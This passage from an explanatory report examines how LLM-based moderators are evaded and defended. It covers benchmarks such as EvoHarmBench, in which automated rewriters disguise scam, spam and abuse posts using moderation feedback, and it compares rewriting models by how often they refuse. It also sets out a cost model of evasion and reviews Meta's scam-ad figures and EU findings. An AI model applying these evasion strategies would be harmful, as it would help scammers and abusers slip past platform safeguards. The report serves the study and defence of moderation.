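Some developers design safety models to handle evasion from the start. *Yuvion LLM* describes a model built through continued pretraining on safety knowledge, then training on evasive content, and finally training to use tools and reason in several steps on difficult cases. The 32-billion-parameter version has a macro F1 of 78.2% on content safety, and the 8-billion version outperforms GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-MAX on several safety tasks.

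*Yuvion VL* (2026) extends the approach to images. Its training data includes small text, watermarks, altered logos and partly covered objects, and its developers keep turning the model's failures into new training examples. The model is open source, which saves other platforms the cost of training one but also lets evaders practise on it for free.

A small specialised model that matches a large general one can screen every post at much lower cost. However, the developers ran these comparisons themselves, partly on their own benchmarks, and an F1 score does not measure how many harmless posts the models flag. Specialised training can be cheap, since Jian and colleagues needed only one GPU per model, but it does not guarantee protection against a poster who keeps trying to evade moderation.

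### Account history, limits and later screening

A platform also knows who wrote a post and how their earlier posts were moderated. Kaushik and Hasan found that a small group of Roblox users accounted for most of the masked messages. Screening that group more closely would cover much of the known trouble without affecting most users. But an account's record contains only what the moderator caught, so skilled evaders and people who open new accounts have clean records. Users whose dialect or topic causes false positives would have bad records through no fault of their own.

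Limiting repeated attempts slows trial and error and gives evaders fewer chances to succeed. TextFooler needs hundreds of queries per text, so such limits would hamper it far more than the layout attack by Yang and colleagues, which was designed with rate limits and account restrictions in mind and usually succeeds on the first try. Evaders can also get around the limits by practising on another model or spreading their attempts over several accounts. Honest users who reword a post after a mistaken removal would run into the same limits.

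Platforms can reveal less in their notices, which should slow evaders who learn from feedback. Roblox replaces blocked text with # characters, which immediately shows users what to change. A notice that arrived an hour later and covered several posts would make it harder to work out which change mattered. EvoHarmBench can't show how much this would slow an evader, because its automated evader always received reasons along with the verdicts.

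When a platform learns a new code word or installs a better model, it can re-screen posts that have already passed. At ContiGuard's 220 posts a second, a million posts would take about 76 minutes on one such system. If the new check wrongly flagged 2% of them, it would produce about 20,000 false positives, so a platform might re-screen only posts that people still read. Because readers will already have seen the harmful posts, re-screening is more useful against a scam advert that stays up for weeks than against an insult that its target read on the first day.

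### Tests against evaders who could adapt

Of the defences, retraining on successful evasions has the best evidence of working against people who can adapt to it. In an experiment by Dinan and colleagues, crowdworkers made new attacks on each retrained classifier and got far fewer messages through, at least until they could write replies in a conversation.

Other defences did worse against evaders who adapted. Ordinary fine-tuning helped little in EvoHarmBench, and Kanwat's retrained guard model failed once the attacker could see its scores. Filters against embedded instructions let more through after a search program adapted the instructions to the judge.

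The tests of ContiGuard, the Chinese examples and the disabled attention heads all used text altered in advance. This matters a great deal for the attention heads, because the attack targeted the classifier before the repair, and an attacker with the same access could run it again on the repaired version. Likewise, someone who knows that a platform normalises characters could use a look-alike character missing from its table, or switch to homophones.

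### Explaining removals without helping evaders

These tests suggest that information about how moderation works helps evaders, which is a reason to withhold it. Neumann and colleagues note that some community moderators may not want to publish the prompts they give a language model, for fear of making evasion easier. But posters can't easily contest a decision without knowing the reason for it. Someone whose post was removed for quoting an insult in order to report it needs to know that the quotation caused the removal.

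Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give affected users a clear and specific statement of reasons when they remove a post or reduce its visibility because it is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. The statement must name the rule, set out the facts behind the decision, disclose any use of automated tools and explain how to challenge the decision. Secretly demoting a post to make evasion harder would therefore normally break the law. Article 20 also requires all but the smallest online platforms to offer an internal complaints system that does not rely on software alone to decide complaints.

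The Act exempts deceptive, high-volume commercial content from the duty to give reasons, so a platform need not explain its decisions to a spammer who posts thousands of scam adverts. Much of EvoHarmBench's material, such as gambling promotions and adverts that divert traffic, might qualify for this exemption, but abuse aimed at one person would not.

For everyone else, a platform can say which rule a post broke without revealing how the filter caught it. "We removed this comment because it insults another user" gives an honest poster something to appeal against. Adding that the score was 0.84, or that the filter had matched "1d10t" to "idiot", would mainly help someone planning another attempt to evade it. Identifying the offending words helps both kinds of poster, so that choice is harder. The platform could identify them by default and give less detail to accounts that repeatedly submit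 close variants of removed posts, as long as the notice still met the legal standard.

The stated reason for removing a post also has to be correct. GPT-4o-mini often correctly flagged disguised Chinese insults but misread the words, so a notice based on its interpretation could misstate what the post meant. The poster could truthfully dispute that reason, and a reviewer who checked only the stated reason might restore a post that broke the rules.

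## Whether generative AI favours posters or platforms

When a better language model comes out, platforms can use it to read disguised posts and scammers can use it to write them, so it isn't obvious which gains more.

Generative AI lets posters produce more content and use trial and error with little effort. Someone who wants fifty versions of an advert no longer has to write them, and a program can submit each version, record which ones stay up and revise the rest. An early example was GPT-4chan, a language model trained on a message board notorious for hate. Shen and colleagues report that bots running it posted 15,000 messages on 4chan in a day, about a tenth of the platform's traffic. Because 4chan doesn't require accounts and moderates lightly, the episode is better evidence of the volume bots can produce than of their ability to evade moderation.

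Generative AI gives platforms moderators that can understand posts despite many simple disguises, policies they can change by editing a prompt, and a cheap source of training examples. A platform can also run an automated evader against its own moderator, with full access to the scores and no risk of losing accounts, and then train the moderator on whatever gets through.

### The evader's choice of rewriting model

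An automated evader's success depends heavily on the model that does the rewriting. Jian and colleagues chose DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp for the main EvoHarmBench tests because it was less cautious than the leading commercial models and would complete most of the work. They then repeated the attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro with two other models in place of DeepSeek. The table shows the readable attack success rates.

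| Type of post | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 94.3% | 51.3% | 14.4% |
| Traffic diversion | 81.6% | 35.1% | 10.1% |
| Spam | 72.4% | 53.8% | 27.1% |
| Gambling and fraud | 71.2% | 35.3% | 7.1% |
| Abuse | 48.3% | 24.0% | 1.2% |
| All posts | 73.0% | 39.9% | 12.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 37.1% of these posts before any rewriting. Only rewriting with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp raised that rate much. Rewriting with Qwen3-32B raised it by less than three percentage points, and rewriting with GPT-5.5 lowered it.

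GPT-5.5 failed mainly because, for 79.5% of the requests, it refused, returned a warning or wrote text that broke no rules. About 60% of the remaining requests succeeded (12.3% of the total), so the model can evidently write effective disguises. The requests it accepted may have been the easier ones, since it did best on spam and worst on abuse. Jian and colleagues report no attempt to get around the refusals, though a determined evader would surely try.

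The gaps between the three models' success rates are also less exact than they look. When the rewriting model changed, so did the judge of whether a rewrite kept the original meaning, and a stricter judge would lower the success rate even if the rewrites were equally good.

An evader needs only one capable model that doesn't refuse. Anyone can download DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and run it on rented hardware, and its developer can't add refusals to copies that people already have. In the HateBench replication, an open Mistral model produced plenty of hate speech when newer OpenAI models produced none. Refusals by commercial models therefore stop casual users more reliably than they stop people who know how to find other models.

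Platforms have a wider choice of models than evaders do, because they can moderate with any model on sale, including those that refuse to help with evasion. This advantage lasts only while the most capable models refuse such help, and only if platforms can afford to run them on a large share of posts.

### What evasion costs

A simple model shows when automated evasion pays. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that succeed, $c$ the cost of one attempt, and $L$ the average account loss per blocked attempt, meaning the chance of losing the account times the price of a new one. For each success, the evader needs $1/p$ attempts on average. If every failure is a blocked post, a published post costs

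$$C = \frac{c + (1-p)L}{p}.$$

If a published post earns $v$ on average, evasion is profitable when $C < v$, which is the same as

$$p > \frac{c+L}{v+L}.$$

Becker and colleagues spent $15 on having GPT-5-mini label at least 16,524 texts, so each label cost at most about 0.09 cents on average. Rewriting a short post and checking that its meaning hasn't changed takes two similar calls to the model, which cost about 0.2 cents in total.

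The other starting values are invented. Suppose a new account costs $1 and the evader loses one account for every ten blocked posts, so $L$ is 10 cents. Suppose also that one published advert in 1,000 brings in $200, so $v$ is 20 cents. The evader then breaks even when 34% of attempts succeed. The table changes one assumption at a time. Its last column uses DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's 73% success rate.

| Assumption | Success rate needed to break even | Profit per published post at 73% |
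|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 34% | 16.0 cents |
| Rewriting is free | 33% | 16.3 cents |
| Rewriting costs ten times as much | 40% | 13.6 cents |
| A person writes each version for 35 cents | Impossible | −31.6 cents |
| Lost accounts cost nothing | 1% | 19.7 cents |
| A new account costs $10 | 84% | −17.3 cents |
| Adverts earn a tenth as much | 85% | −2.0 cents |

The estimate of 35 cents for a few minutes' human work is roughly what Jian and colleagues paid annotators per post (2.45 yuan). At that price, a spammer who pays for a new version for every attempt loses money even if every attempt succeeds. Without AI, a spammer would therefore have to reuse the same text, which is easier to recognise. Language models made new versions affordable, but a further fall in their price would hardly matter because rewriting is already a small part of the cost.

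A change in the price of accounts or the income from each post can reverse the result. When accounts are free, evasion is profitable even against a moderator that blocks 98% of attempts, but when they cost $10, blocking 27% is enough to make it unprofitable. A platform may therefore gain more by making accounts harder to replace than by using a slightly better moderator.

The 73% figure probably overstates the evader's success, because EvoHarmBench scored each strategy on the same posts used to develop it. Using Qwen3-32B's 40% instead lowers the profit under the starting values to 4.5 cents.

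### What screening costs

The platform has to pay to screen every post, including the harmless ones. At 0.09 cents each, screening a million posts costs about $900. If 1,000 of them are disguised violations, the platform spends 90 cents per disguised violation, or 450 times what the evader spent on rewriting it. This comparison overstates the platform's disadvantage, because the same screening also catches undisguised violations.

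Checking false positives can cost more than the screening itself. If the moderator wrongly flags 2% of a million posts and people check each flagged post for 35 cents, the checks cost $7,000. A stricter moderator may therefore save little money even if it catches more evaders, unless software does the checking too.

These prices help explain why platforms are replacing reviewers. Meta counts hundreds of billions of new pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram each quarter. Screening 200 billion of them with a language model at 0.09 cents each would cost $180 million, while having people read them at 35 cents each would cost $70 billion. Photos and videos would cost more than short texts, but a platform can use cheaper classifiers for easy cases and send only the rest to a language model.

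However, a cheaper first check will probably let more disguised posts through, because an evader only has to get past the model that makes the decision, even if the platform owns a better one.

### Scam adverts in 2025 and 2026

Scam adverts provide some of the best field evidence because regulators and outside researchers have looked for the ones Meta missed. In internal documents revealed in November 2025, Meta estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day, according to PPC Land's *Meta removes 134 million scam ads in 2025 amid expanding fraud crisis*. Meta also projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from adverts for scams and banned goods.

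Meta disputes the revenue estimate. Its spokesman told the Reuters journalists Horwitz and Tham that the figure included many legitimate adverts, but declined to give a corrected one. The Record reports that another Meta representative, Agranovich, called the 10% figure misleading.

Meta's own figures suggest progress. The company removed over 159 million scam adverts in 2025, 92% of them before anyone had reported them. Its spokesman said user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months. According to Meta (2026), newer AI systems in early tests found 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught. One system also reduced views of adverts with scams and other serious violations by 7%.

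None of these numbers measures how many scams got through. The 92% covers only adverts that Meta removed, and the 7% reduction leaves 93% of the views. The fall in user reports is more informative, but people also report less when reporting is difficult or seems pointless.

Debunk.org, a Lithuanian group whose reports get priority under EU law, had 26,255 Facebook pages taken down in 2025, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026). The group estimates that these pages were responsible for about 5.9 million adverts. Large campaigns were therefore getting past Meta's checks, though one small organisation's reports can't show whether the total number of such adverts was rising or falling.

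On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam adverts. Its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of deceptive adverts with billions of views in the EU. The Commission faults Meta for failing to adequately detect fake accounts that post such adverts in bulk, often automatically, and for giving users inadequate tools to report them. The criticism of the reporting tools is a reason to be careful with Meta's 58% figure. Meta "firmly" rejects the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), and can still contest them before any final decision.

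These figures are strong evidence that scams get through, but weak evidence that AI rewriting is the reason, because none of them separates adverts with disguised text from plainly worded ones. Some of the scams the Commission describes use AI-made images or videos of public figures, and a moderator that reads only the text might miss them.

### Measured changes in other areas

Meta credits one improvement in its regular statistics to "deploying LLMs to close enforcement gaps". Adult nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% of views on Facebook in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Most other kinds of violation stayed about level. Violent and graphic content rose by about 0.05 percentage points on both Facebook and Instagram, which Meta attributes to events in the news.

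The fall in nudity could be real, but Meta may have changed its measuring method at the same time. In March 2026, the company said it was starting to use AI to measure violations and that its next reports would reflect this. Like the change in reviewer training on Instagram, this could change the measured rate even if users saw as much nudity as before. Relabelling some of the older samples with the new method would show whether the fall was real.

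Removals have also become more accurate, at least on Instagram. Global Dating Insights reports that 87% of Instagram's removals were correct in the third quarter of 2025, and by mid-2026 the share had risen to about 92%. On Facebook it was just over 90% at both times. Better models may explain part of Instagram's improvement, but a platform can also raise this share by removing only obvious violations.

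Meta narrowed its automated enforcement in January 2025. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that scanning for every kind of violation had led to too many mistakes, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Social Media Today points out that removing less naturally leads to fewer mistakes, and reports that Meta's proactive detection of bullying fell by 20%. This drop probably reflects Meta's decision about what to enforce, so it isn't evidence that posters got better at evading detection.

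Facebook's figures on fake accounts give some idea of how easily evaders can replace accounts they lose. Meta (2026) reports acting against 692 million fake accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. Yet its estimate of the share of daily users that were fake rose from about 4% to 5%. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend, but the removals didn't stop people from creating many more fake accounts.

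### Replacing reviewers with models

Meta plans to have AI do over 90% of its content review for some formats, and the plan covers both posts and adverts, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. The plan shows that Meta considers the models good enough for the price, but not that they withstand evasion.

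Language models also affect which posts human reviewers see. EMARKETER reports that Meta uses them to remove posts from review queues when it is sure there is no violation. This frees reviewers for harder cases, but a model that fails to detect the violation in a disguised post could now remove it from the queue before a reviewer sees it.

Wrongful bans can harm users. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes people who lost Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and often found that AI handled their appeals too. These mistakes matter for the cost model because closing accounts more readily is one way to make evasion unprofitable. A scammer loses about a dollar when an account is closed, while an honest user may lose years of photos and contacts.

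### Where researchers, Meta and regulators disagree

Meta argues that AI suits areas where "adversarial actors are constantly changing their tactics", such as scams and drug sales. It says the newer systems can adapt to code words, emoji and slang, and cover languages spoken by 98% of people online. Meta also says it lets an AI system make decisions only after the system has consistently outperformed existing methods, in tests that compare it with Meta's most experienced reviewers. Meta has not published figures from these tests for posts that people kept revising to evade detection.

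Jian and colleagues, most of whom work at Alibaba, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about such posts. They see a basic weakness in language models, which often fail to recover a meaning that people still understand. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a new model can catch more of today's scams than reviewers did and still fail against someone who gets twelve rounds of feedback.

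Shen and colleagues warn that language models make automated hate campaigns easier to run and harder to detect. Becker and colleagues agree that the models make abuse easier to produce, but in their replication they also found that commercial models' safeguards and OpenAI's moderation had improved somewhat.

The European Commission wants Meta to verify who is behind adverts, make bulk reporting easier, share warnings with banks, and give human reviewers enough training and resources. It is less concerned with which model reads the adverts. In the cost model, verification raises the price of an account, which is one of the few changes that turned a profit into a loss. Meta could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, so the decision could also change how much it is willing to spend.

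The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, focuses on people whom platforms moderate wrongly. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) recall that the group called for highly transparent automated moderation early in the pandemic. In their follow-up, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay—Accountability Must Keep Pace* (2026), they accept that platforms won't abandon automation and ask for more accountability instead. A platform could stop evaders and still fail by this standard if it removed too much lawful speech.

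### Casual abusers, organised groups and scammers

Generative AI probably favours platforms over casual abusers. Someone who insults a stranger in anger is more likely to misspell a word than to run an automated evader, and current models can recognise most simple misspellings. Commercial chatbots may refuse to help or soften the insult. In EvoHarmBench, abuse was the hardest category to disguise, even for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

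The cost of searching for a good disguise also matters more to someone with a single target. EvoHarmBench's evader received about 260 verdicts on an average cluster. If half of them were blocks, the search would cost about $13.50 under the cost model's starting values. A scammer who reused the result for 1,000 adverts would pay 1.4 cents per advert, while an abuser would pay the full $13.50 for one insult. Abusers could avoid most of this cost by practising on a free model at home, but few are likely to bother.

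The wording of posts may not be the main obstacle for organised political campaigns. Meta's March 2026 report describes a Pakistani network that used AI to identify targets, write in several languages and generate realistic videos, and a Russian network that passed off AI-generated content as grassroots African news. Such posts can be acceptable individually, because it is the false identity behind them that breaks the rules. A language-model moderator that reads single posts can't detect this, so the platform has to look for accounts that act together.

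AI makes it cheaper to run many personas in many languages, but it can't instantly give them a real audience. Meta says it disrupted one Iranian network before the network had built an audience. Losing accounts that took months to develop sets an operator back, which helps the platform, although a government may keep funding an operation when a business would give up. By contrast, members of hate groups with a private vocabulary already understand the code and rarely report one another.

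Scammers have the most to gain because they can reuse a disguise across thousands of adverts, test it automatically and profit from very few victims. Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes criminal syndicates with specialised roles and training, and the company removed 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres in 2025. Some of these groups post convincing lifestyle content to win people's trust, then move the conversation to private messages or another app, so the public post may contain nothing for a moderator to catch.

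Scammers also depend on a steady supply of accounts and on payments from victims, and AI rewriting provides neither. Advertiser checks and bank warnings could therefore hurt scammers even if their text passes every moderator. The effect would be smaller if they could easily steal or cheaply buy accounts that had already passed the checks.
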